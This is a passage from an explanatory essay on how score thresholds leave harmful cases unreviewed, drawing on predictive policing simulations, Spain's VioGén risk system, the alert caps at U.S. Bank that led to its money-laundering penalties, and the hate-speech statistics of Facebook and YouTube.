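The model optimistically assumes that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at its true rate. Even so, the system does not arrive at the true rates. If the two areas have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely.

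Suppose that an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. The right split would give B about 52 percent of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead tends to 100 percent. The number of balls of each colour grows in proportion to its current size multiplied by the area's crime rate, so B's colour grows slightly faster and eventually makes up nearly all the balls.

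They also ran the urn model with Oakland figures from Lum and Isaac's study, pairing the area with the most recorded incidents with the area that had the second most. The first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but the model moved towards giving it all of them. In year-long simulations, the allocations from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right split.

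Police records also include crimes that residents report, which officers do not have to be present for. When the researchers gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight in their model, and assumed that reports followed the true crime rates, most of the runaway effect disappeared but some error remained. For the areas with rates of 10 and 11 percent, their formula gives B about 53.6 percent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4. For the two Oakland areas, it gives about 60 percent instead of 56.7.

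Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If officers go to A 90 percent of the time, the system ignores 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B. Suppose A and B have equal crime, and officers discover a crime on a fraction λ of visits to either. New records then arrive from A at a rate of 0.9 × λ × 0.1 and from B at 0.1 × λ × 0.9. Both equal 0.09λ, so the records no longer reflect where the officers went. In the urn model, the same correction means drawing a second ball and adding a new one only if the two colours differ. In simulations, the corrected urn converged to the true split, and PredPol fluctuated around it when given data filtered in the same way.

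The correction works because the urn model selects areas at random, so even low-ranked areas get occasional visits. A strict threshold allows no visits to the low-score bin, so that bin would produce no records to keep. Ensign and colleagues also warn that their remedies may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true crime rates.

Such feedback loops can also arise without predictive software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot spots policing, which maps where past crimes cluster, by simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of conditions. Both methods produced feedback. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and it usually treated Black and White neighbourhoods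 more equally. But its bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last. In some settings, the bias shifted towards extra patrols in White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result.

### The Los Angeles experiment

Simulations depend on their assumptions, and the main field evidence points the other way. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses an experiment run in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty target boxes, each 500 feet square. Random assignment determined whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

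The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the target boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions but fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third, Foothill.

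This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' choices did, but much weaker evidence about feedback. The experiment compared two ways of choosing boxes, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether arrests were biased under both. It also switched methods from day to day within the same division, so any records that patrols had slowly distorted would have been present under both methods. Semsar and colleagues also note that the study did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use.

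### Whether victims' reports break the loop

Brantingham and colleagues answer the Oakland study more directly. They say most such systems rely on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, rather than arrests. Victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports and police at the scene about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If a household reports a burglary whether or not a patrol car was nearby, the patrols do not generate the data used to direct them.

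The urn model supports this argument as long as people in different places are equally likely to report crime, but often they aren't. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, in which between 13 and 33 percent of crime victims, depending on the district, had told the police. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and made two records, one of all the crimes and one of only those reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on each record and had it choose, every day, the 50 squares on a one-kilometre grid where it predicted the most crime.

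The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district, but the model trained on reported crimes did not. In Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, the second model predicted only 20.4 percent of the true number. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, it predicted 126.1 percent. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it, so the two districts in effect had different thresholds that nobody had set.

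Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate to correct for unreported crimes brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but it often picked the wrong squares. A district-wide rate doesn't show which streets had the unreported crimes. To fix that, the city would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas.

These crimes are simulated, and the size of the effect will vary from city to city. Guessing which neighbourhoods report least is also risky. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research that found some of the highest reporting rates for assaults in which both people were Black. But their simulation contains no patrols, so the error cannot come from a feedback loop. Using victims' reports can stop patrols from distorting the data but still leave a blind spot where people do not call the police. That blind spot will not necessarily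 grow, but more years of the same data will not remove it.

### Harms that come to light without inspection

How much an organisation can learn about the cases it missed depends partly on the type of harm. The owner of a stolen car notices the theft, but drug possession and understated tax returns usually have no victim to complain, so the authorities learn of them mainly by looking. When a harm comes to light without a search, the organisation can go back and check what score the case had received.

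Killings are among the harms most likely to come to light whatever the risk score, so Spain's VioGén system is a useful test. Police use it when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers answer a standard set of questions about the case, and the system assigns a risk level that guides how much protection she gets.

Until 2025, VioGén had five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. According to the Ministerio de Igualdad, Spain's equality ministry, women at the low level and above always received police protection measures, which were more intensive at higher levels. Women at the negligible level received the same measures as anyone else who reports a crime, a review of their risk every three months, and protection if police thought it necessary. Police have already dealt with every woman VioGén scores, so the score affects how much attention she gets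 afterwards, not whether police see her case at all.

VioGén rated Lobna Hemid low risk, and her husband then killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. The AI Incident Database's *Fatalities Reportedly Occur Despite VioGén Algorithm's Low or Negligible Risk Scores* records a review of 98 homicides in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

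More than half of these victims were at the bottom of VioGén's scale, but that alone doesn't show that it ranks women badly, because most women in the system were there too. The Star reports 92,000 active cases, of which VioGén rated 83 percent as little risk. The table compares the deaths with what a score with no predictive value would produce, on the assumption that the other 43 women were at the medium level or above.

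| VioGén level | Share of active cases | Deaths among the 98 | Deaths expected if levels meant nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83% | 55 | 81 |
| Medium or above | 17% | 43 | 17 |

On these figures, women at the medium level or above died at about 3.8 times the rate of the others, so the ranking correctly placed the group at greater risk higher. But because 83 percent of cases were at the bottom two levels, most deaths would still occur there unless the death rate at the higher levels were nearly five times as high.

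The comparison is rough because the 83 percent describes cases in 2024, while the homicides happened over a longer period, and because the Ministerio de Igualdad counts a woman twice if two men have abused her. The ratio also depends heavily on the share of women at each level. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a report by the Spanish algorithm-auditing group Eticas, states that only 3 percent of women were rated medium or above, which would make the ratio about 25 instead of 3.8. If police protection prevents some killings at the higher levels, the death rate there understates the danger those women faced, and the system ranks risk better than the ratio suggests.

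Even when higher scores correspond to higher risk, many people who are later harmed can receive low scores. If medium is the threshold for more intensive protection, 44 percent of the 98 homicide cases were rated at or above it. Deaths are only a small part of the harm. The Star reports that about 8 percent of women at the negligible level and 14 percent at the low level said they had been harmed again. Applied to the roughly 76,000 active cases at those levels, these rates would mean between 6,000 and 11,000 women. The rates include only women who came forward again, and a woman who got little help the first time may not.

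A review team knows the outcomes of high-scoring cases only, while an outside auditor working from murder trials knows the scores only of women who were killed. This auditor can estimate recall but cannot compare death rates between risk levels. Eticas was in this position. According to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, it offered in 2018 to audit VioGén internally for free, but the interior ministry did not approve the plan, so Eticas used interviews and public court data instead. It identified 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had earlier reported abuse to the police, but it did not have the ministry's data on the women who survived.

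Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad has since set a new protocol for assessing risk in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which accompanies a new version of the system called VioGén 2. According to a summary by the trade union CCOO, the protocol abolishes the negligible level and keeps the other four. If the old rule for the low level still applies, every woman in the system now gets some protection. This changes the threshold for protection but does not by itself improve the ranking. It also makes death rates at the low level hard to compare before and after 2025, because that level now includes women whom the old system would have rated negligible.

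The argument over VioGén continued through 2026. In July, the prosecutor for violence against women, María Eugenia Prendes, rejected claims that the system was failing (Peralta, 2026, *La fiscala de Violencia sobre la Mujer rechaza que existan fallos*). In November, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reported that there were 106,992 active cases and that eight women had restraining orders in place when they were killed. A court had already recognised the danger in those eight cases, so a higher score might not have changed the outcome.

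Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén in October because only 1 percent of active cases, roughly 1,100 across Spain, were at the high or extreme level, according to López Quiroga (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*. Such a small share could mean that the threshold is too high, that the system ranks cases poorly, or that extreme danger is in fact rare. To tell these explanations apart, the review would need the number of killings and serious assaults at each level and how long women had spent at that level.

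## Setting the threshold, with evidence from banks

An organisation can set its threshold according to which cases are worth a reviewer's time or how many cases its reviewers have time for. The second threshold can be much higher than the first, and an organisation that uses it won't review the cases that score between the two, even though they are worth reviewing.

### Thresholds by cost and by staffing

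Let p be the chance that a case is harmful, L the loss if it is, r the share of that loss that a review would avert, and c the cost of the review. On average a review averts a loss of p × L × r, so it is worth doing when p is above c / (L × r). If a review costs $20, a harmful case costs $10,000 and a review averts half the loss, the threshold is 20 / 5,000, or 0.4 percent. A case just above this threshold is worth reviewing, even though about 249 in 250 such cases will turn out to be harmless.

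The threshold falls to 0.04 percent when L is $100,000 and rises to 4 percent when L is $1,000, so an organisation whose cases differ in severity should rank them by p × L instead of by p alone. It also has to decide whose losses to count. A bank that moves criminals' money may lose nothing, while the people the criminals defrauded lose a great deal. The cost rule works only if the score is well calibrated near the threshold.

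The staffing rule is simpler because nobody has to estimate a probability or a loss. If staff can review k cases, the system sends them the k cases with the highest scores. But the threshold then changes with the number of cases. Suppose staff can read 1,000 cases a month, the score is accurate, and the number of cases doubles.

| Chance of harm | Cases before | Read before | Cases after | Read after |
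|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 97,000 | 0 | 194,000 | 0 |

The threshold has risen from 2 to 5 percent, although no case has become safer. With the costs given above, reading a 2 percent case averts $100 of harm on average and costs $20, so skipping 1,000 of them a month loses $80,000. The usual statistics don't show this loss, because precision rises from 3.5 to 5 percent and the number of harmful cases found rises from 35 to 50. But among the cases worth reading, staff now miss 40 harmful ones, up from 10.

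In any month, the best a fixed staff can do is read the k most valuable cases. The cost rule gives how large k should be. In the example, k is 3,000 before the increase and 6,000 after it, so the gap between the two rules is a matter of how many staff to hire.

A team can't answer that question from its average precision. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 cases and find 100 harmful ones. The first team finds all of them among its 200 highest-scoring cases. The second finds them spread evenly, including 10 among its 100 lowest-scoring cases. Both have a precision of 10 percent, but only the second team has a reason to lower its threshold, because the cases just below it are probably about as risky as the lowest-scoring ones it reviewed. A team can check its own records to see how many of its lowest-scoring reviewed cases were harmful.

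### How banks monitor transactions

Banks have to watch for money laundering and report suspicious activity. In the United States, they file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. They must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they have reason to suspect involve illegal funds or have no lawful purpose. The success rates that banks quote are therefore based on suspicions rather than proven crimes.

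*Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, describes how transaction monitoring usually works. Analysts begin with a scenario, such as criminals splitting a large sum into small deposits and then moving the money abroad. They turn it into a rule with thresholds, such as raising an alert when a customer transfers more than 90 percent of a deposit to another account within seven days. Criminals who wait eight days would not trigger this alert. Staff quickly check each alert, experienced analysts investigate the ones that still look odd, and the bank decides which to report.

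Below-threshold testing checks whether such a rule is too strict:

1. Staff pick a band just below the threshold, such as transactions that would raise an alert if the limit were 10 percent lower.
2. They draw a sample from that band.
3. Investigators review the sample as if each item had raised an alert.
4. The bank works out what share deserved a report. If the share is high, it lowers the threshold and tests the next band down.

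The bank can use the share found in the band in the cost rule, as an estimate of p for the next cases it would read. Vis calculates that an analyst spending ten minutes per transaction would take about 88 hours to review 264 transactions on each side of a single threshold. Vis recommends halving the range of possible thresholds with each test, which required the fewest reviews in simulations on artificial data.

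### The alert limits at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran below-threshold tests for about five years, and they repeatedly showed that it was reviewing too few alerts. Most of what follows comes from a statement of facts that its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to in 2018 with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The criminal case covered 2009 to 2014, but the bank was already limiting alerts before 2009.

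In 2004, the bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace. One of its tools gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set this tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, whatever the scores were. The number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank had grown. Internal memos usually explained that investigators should concentrate on a different tool, a set of 22 rules called Queries, which was better at finding suspicious activity. But the bank undermined this reasoning by also capping the six Queries that produced the most alerts. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, a figure that may include duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

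For much of this period, the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work wrote to the chief compliance officer about staffing. He expected 47 percent more suspicious activity reports than in 2007, with 15.6 percent more staff. He also described the below-threshold tests, in which investigators had reviewed 47 items that fell less than 10 percent outside the alert threshold, and 17 of them led to a report. He put this at 26 percent, though 17 out of 47 is 36 percent. He warned that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should be investigating more alerts. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

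Later results were even higher, with the employee who ran the tests reporting in November 2011 that between 30 and 80 percent of the sampled items, depending on the Query, had led to reports over the past year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50 percent. Over the whole period, the rate was regularly above 25 percent, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to investigate the extra alerts.

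In April 2012, the bank stopped testing, mainly because the tests kept turning up suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to pursue. The employee who prepared the official minutes left this out, partly because he knew that the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them. Instead, he wrote that most of the suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually rise above it and be reviewed then. The employee who came up with this argument acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had risen above the threshold. The argument also ignored the delay before those reviews.

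A new anti-money-laundering officer joined in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed limit of 500 alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced it with a fixed score threshold, but they chose the score that would produce about 500 alerts a month. Anyone who saw only the new threshold would have thought it was based on risk.

An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the level of monitoring on the size of the staff. The officials hid the limits from the OCC, and the chief compliance officer removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. In early 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the limits, and the bank later agreed to review old transactions without them. According to FinCEN, this look-back consisted of several analyses of different six-month periods. It produced 24,179 further alerts and 2,121 late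 reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN also says that checking the remaining years would have turned up many more.

U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million OCC penalty, and prosecutors deferred two criminal charges for two years. FinCEN assessed another $185 million but accepted $70 million on top of the other payments, for a total of $598 million.

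The bank was penalized for its alert limits and also for failing to report Scott Tucker, a customer whose illegal payday lending business took in more than $2 billion, most of which passed through the bank. In April 2011, SearchSpace raised an alert on an account linked to Tucker's brother. An analyst asked the bankers who handled the account to explain the transactions, then closed the alert without an answer as a 30-day deadline approached. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have fixed that, and without more staff it might have made such hurried decisions more common.

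### Why the tests and the look-back gave different percentages

Between 30 and 80 percent of the items in the 2011 tests led to a report, but the look-back produced only 2,121 reports from 24,179 alerts, or 8.8 percent. Both figures can be right because they describe different cases. In the tests, investigators sampled items just outside the limits on four Queries, which should have been the most suspicious of the unread alerts. The look-back went much further down the ranking. It covered 1.7 billion deposit-account transactions, used a wider set of Queries, and added customers and transfers that the old monitoring had largely ignored. Suspicious cases should become rarer further down a ranking, so the average over everything added is lower than the rate at the top. One report may also cover several alerts, which would lower the ratio further.

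An outside consultant, like the bank's own testers, found a high rate. In about 2014, the consultant sampled 68 accounts that Queries had flagged but that fell below the alert limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38 percent.

Neither percentage measures how common suspicious activity was in the low-score bin as a whole. The look-back on alert limits and Queries led to 1,528 of the late reports, about one for every 1.1 million deposit account transactions.

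### What below-threshold testing leaves out

U.S. Bank's tests would have missed a launderer whose behaviour matched none of the 22 Queries, because he would have been far below every threshold. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argues in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that lowering a threshold by about 10 percent is unlikely to improve detection much. It would rather have banks test entirely new models on the unread transactions, and study the reports that began with a tip from front-line staff to see what the software had missed. At U.S. Bank, a 10 percent band was full of suspicious activity, probably because the bank had set the threshold so high to suit its staffing. A bank with a better threshold could find very little in the same band and still have a serious blind spot further down.

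U.S. Bank also suppressed alerts for a reason unrelated to their scores. Once an account had triggered an alert, the Queries produced no more alerts on it for 90 days, however suspicious its later activity was. A 2013 review of three Queries estimated that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Some of that activity could have been far above the threshold, so a below-threshold test would not have found it.

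Checking cases that score just below a threshold misses cases that have no score. From May 2009, U.S. Bank let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches. In 2012, it handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Officials knew that SearchSpace would not monitor the non-customers' transfers, and the bank ranked the service among its riskiest in internal documents. Branch employees sometimes filled out forms about transfers that worried them, but nobody investigated the forms that raised money laundering concerns until June 2013. The bank stopped offering the service to non-customers on July 1, 2014.

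The look-back on these transfers covered 650,000 transactions and led to 431 late reports, or about one in 1,500. That is roughly 700 times the rate per transaction in the deposit accounts. The sums were small, averaging about $28,000 per report. The gap involving high-risk customers and cash handling services had the fewest late reports, at 162, but the highest value, at more than $380 million, over half of the total. The bank's risk ratings for customers had left out basic facts such as citizenship and occupation.

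### The case for limits and the regulator's answer

There is a reasonable case for capacity limits, because investigators can read only so many alerts. If a bank lowers its threshold without hiring anyone, the extra alerts pile up or get a hurried look. The Wolfsberg Group also says that more reports do not necessarily mean less crime. It says banks file defensively to avoid trouble with regulators, and that the volume can exceed what the authorities are able to analyse. It knows of no reliable evidence that useful information has grown in proportion to the number of reports, and it thinks a system that aims for 100 percent recall is likely to be ineffective. This is a dispute about r in the cost rule, since a report can't avert any harm if no investigator uses it.

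FinCEN treats staff size as the bank's choice. It had already told the industry that it considered it reckless to cap alerts according to staff size. When it announced the penalty, its director, Kenneth Blanco, said U.S. Bank had chosen to manipulate its software instead of increasing its capacity. The bank was able to expand. After 2015 it spent more than $200 million on the programme, and by 2018 it had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

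FinCEN has the stronger argument in the case of U.S. Bank. The Wolfsberg Group's reasoning supports limits based on evidence about which reports are useful, but the bank did not set its limits that way. At the 50 percent rate in the bank's tests, a review is worth doing if a report averts harm worth more than twice the cost of the review. At the look-back's 8.8 percent, a report has to avert about 11 times the cost. The bank could have argued that its reports were worth less than that, but it stopped the tests instead. The broader complaint still stands, because FinCEN says some of the late reports pointed to troubling potential crimes but does not say how many investigations followed.

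### Is a score that ends scrutiny a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It therefore matters whether a score counts as such a decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score but would not reveal how it had weighted her data, and it argued that lenders make the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score is a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU was also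 worried that if only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank would be unable to explain it.

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score can be a decision when one lender uses it and only information when another does, and that the scoring agency may not know in advance which it will be.

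A score used as a gate fits the court's reasoning well, since it determines whether anyone examines the case. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, had already raised the possibility that a process with human involvement overall is fully automated for some of the people it handles, which fairly describes the low-score bin. But the decision must also significantly affect the person scored, and a low score does not harm a launderer whose transfers go unexamined. Only the person scored has the rights to an explanation, to human intervention and to challenge the result, so the people the launderer stole from cannot use them. Article 22 could help more when the person scored is also the one harmed, like the sick patients whose scores kept them out of the American care programme.

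The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which can include risks to outsiders. But the duty does not entitle a victim to have anyone read a particular case, and an organisation could probably comply while leaving most low-scored cases unread. The duty will not apply until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The 2026 amendment delayed the oversight duty for Annex III systems without changing it, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

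Scott Tucker's borrowers had no right to make U.S. Bank review Tucker's accounts either. American law required the bank to do so and left enforcement to regulators and prosecutors. When the case ended, the U.S. Attorney's Office said it would recommend giving the bank's forfeited money to Tucker's victims.

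## Content moderation queues and random samples of views

U.S. Bank's tests looked only at transactions just outside its alert limits. Large social media platforms check more widely by having people label a random sample of what users saw, including posts that no system had flagged. Users can also report harmful posts they come across, which is help that a bank watching for money laundering mostly lacks.

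### How a post reaches a reviewer

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, checks posts with software and sends those that the software can't easily classify to human reviewers. These reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless or only mildly offensive. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a newer system in which software ranks reported and automatically detected posts together by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. If the software rates a violation as nearly certain, it may remove the post without human review.

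Meta's account doesn't give the weights. A simple version would multiply the chance of a violation by its severity and by the number of people likely to see the post. Suppose posts A and B would be equally severe violations. Post A is 90 percent likely to break the rules and will reach 100 people, while post B is 20 percent likely to break them and will reach 100,000. Post A has 90 expected harmful views and post B has 20,000, so reviewers get post B first. This is a sensible way to reduce harmful views, but reviewers may never get to post A, even though it is much more likely to break the rules.

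User reports can also put a post in the queue, but they don't guarantee human review. Meta's software handles some reports automatically and may take no action. Meta also uses language models as a second-stage filter to remove posts from review queues when there is high confidence that they are harmless, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Reviewers' decisions then train the detection software, which creates the problem of selective labels.

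### The Christchurch livestream

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shooting on Facebook. The company's detection software did not flag the video. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that this was because the software needed thousands of examples to learn a type of video, and such attacks are rare. If a looser detector flagged thousands of livestreamed video games, reviewers could miss a real attack among them.

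The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. Facebook said that nobody reported it in that time, and the first report in its records came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended. But Jared Holt, a reporter for Right Wing Watch, said he had reported the stream while it was live, according to Business Insider.

The timing mattered because Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, in the hope of sending help. It gave recently ended videos the same priority only if users reported them for suicide. The first user to report the Christchurch video and several later ones gave other reasons, so their reports went through other procedures. New Zealand Police told ABC News that they contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m., 48 minutes after the first emergency call. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, after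 about 4,000 views.

Automatic detection and user reports had therefore both failed to get the video to a reviewer quickly. More training examples might have helped the software. The report category was a separate problem that Facebook could fix by changing a rule. Rosen said the company was reconsidering which categories should get faster review.

In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. The blocked copies were about 80 percent of those Facebook found, a figure that leaves out any copies it missed.

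### The proactive rate and the posts nobody found

The same limitation affects the proactive rate, a statistic that platforms often quote. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as the number of posts the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the posts it acted on. For hate speech on Facebook, the rate rose from 23.6 percent when Meta first published it to more than 97 percent in 2021. Meta acknowledges that the rate excludes violations the company never detected.

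A platform can raise its proactive rate by catching fewer hateful posts. If it reviews fewer user reports while its software stays the same, the posts found by software make up a larger share of those it catches.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed after automatic detection | 4,850 | 4,850 |
| Removed after a user report | 4,850 | 150 |
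| Proactive rate | 50% | 97% |
| Recall | 9.7% | 5% |

Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, describes internal documents showing that two years earlier Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints. Facebook also made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Together, these changes made its software look more successful in public statistics than it was.

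Companies also describe the proactive rate in words that suggest recall. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* claims that automated flagging detects 94 percent of all violating content on YouTube. The company's enforcement report counts removed videos by how YouTube first identified them, so the 94 percent is almost certainly a share of removed videos.

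Facebook's internal estimates of recall were far lower. Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied tens of thousands of documents before leaving in May 2021, and her lawyers used them in complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2 percent of the views of hate speech, and thought that getting beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term would be very hard without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3 to 5 percent for hate speech and 0.6 percent for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. A third document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, says Facebook was deleting less than 5 percent of all the hate speech posted, and describes even that figure as optimistic.

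The first two of these employ​ees' estimates concern views and automated removals, while the third concerns posts. But they all put recall in the low single digits when the company was publishing very high proactive rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasts the estimate of less than 5 percent with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in 2020 that Facebook removes 94 percent of the hate speech it finds. Both figures could be accurate, since Zuckerberg's covers only the hate speech that Facebook found.

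The documents also describe XCheck, a programme that in 2020 shielded certain high-profile accounts from most enforcement. Facebook was reviewing less than 10 percent of the content XCheck covered. The company said XCheck added a step so that it could enforce its rules accurately on content that needed more understanding. A better classifier would have done little about violations by these accounts.

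Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, replied that the best measure was how much hate speech people saw, not how much Facebook removed, and that this had fallen to about 5 in every 10,000 views. Facebook sets a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would delete posts by people describing or condemning hate speech they had received. When it is less sure, it may show a post to fewer people instead.

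This is a fair point about harm, since a hateful post that almost nobody sees does less damage. But Rosen gave no competing estimate of the share of hate speech that Facebook removed. Facebook can also show a post to fewer people without anyone reviewing it, and the Journal reported that Facebook did not punish the accounts behind such posts.

### How platforms sample views

Rosen preferred to measure prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating posts. Facebook (2019) estimates it by drawing a random sample of views and having people label the posts. Prevalence includes views of violating posts that Facebook had not yet detected, that were waiting for review, that a reviewer had wrongly cleared, or that no one ever detected or reported, so it is broader than a count of misses. Its great advantage is that a post can enter the sample without being flagged or reported.

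YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that are of videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how YouTube calculates it:

1. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube sorts views into four groups by score. Views of videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, form a fifth group.
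2. YouTube draws a random sample of views from every group each day. It samples the riskier groups more heavily, because that makes the overall estimate more precise.
3. Trained reviewers judge the sampled videos.
4. YouTube weights each group's result by that group's share of all views, so the heavier sampling of risky videos does not distort the total.

Barnett tested the method on an invented population meant to resemble YouTube's. The fourth column below follows from the two before it.

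| Risk group | Share of views | Rate of violations | Share of all violating views | Views sampled in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 20% | 2,098 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 25% | 828 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 25% | 584 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 25% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 5% | 234 |

The high-risk group's violation rate is a hundred times that of the lowest group, yet three-quarters of the violating views are outside the high-risk group. A platform that reviewed only that group would miss them, but the sample includes some. On average, the day's sample would contain about 24 violating views, only about one of them from the lowest group. YouTube combines the daily results into a quarterly estimate of the violation rate, which in early 2021 was 0.18 percent, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points.

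Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judged the method sound. Google commissioned and paid for his review. He did not have YouTube's underlying data, and he did not evaluate its classifier or the quality of its reviewers' decisions. His conclusion gives the violation rate as about 0.01 percent, but his table of YouTube's results shows 0.18 percent.

Google's *Transparency Report* shows the rate falling from between 0.63 and 0.72 percent at the end of 2017 to between 0.08 and 0.09 percent at the end of 2024. The series gives one rate for all views, but the rate in the lowest-risk group would reveal more about the blind spot. YouTube must already estimate that rate to calculate the overall rate.

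A rule change can raise or lower the rate even if people watch the same videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in 2025 to stricter rules on online gambling. Labelling can also introduce errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company had begun using AI to help measure prevalence. Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) likewise describes using a language model to label the sample. AI labelling makes larger samples affordable, but if the labelling model misses the same violating posts as the detection model, those posts will be counted as harmless.

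### What a sample of views leaves out

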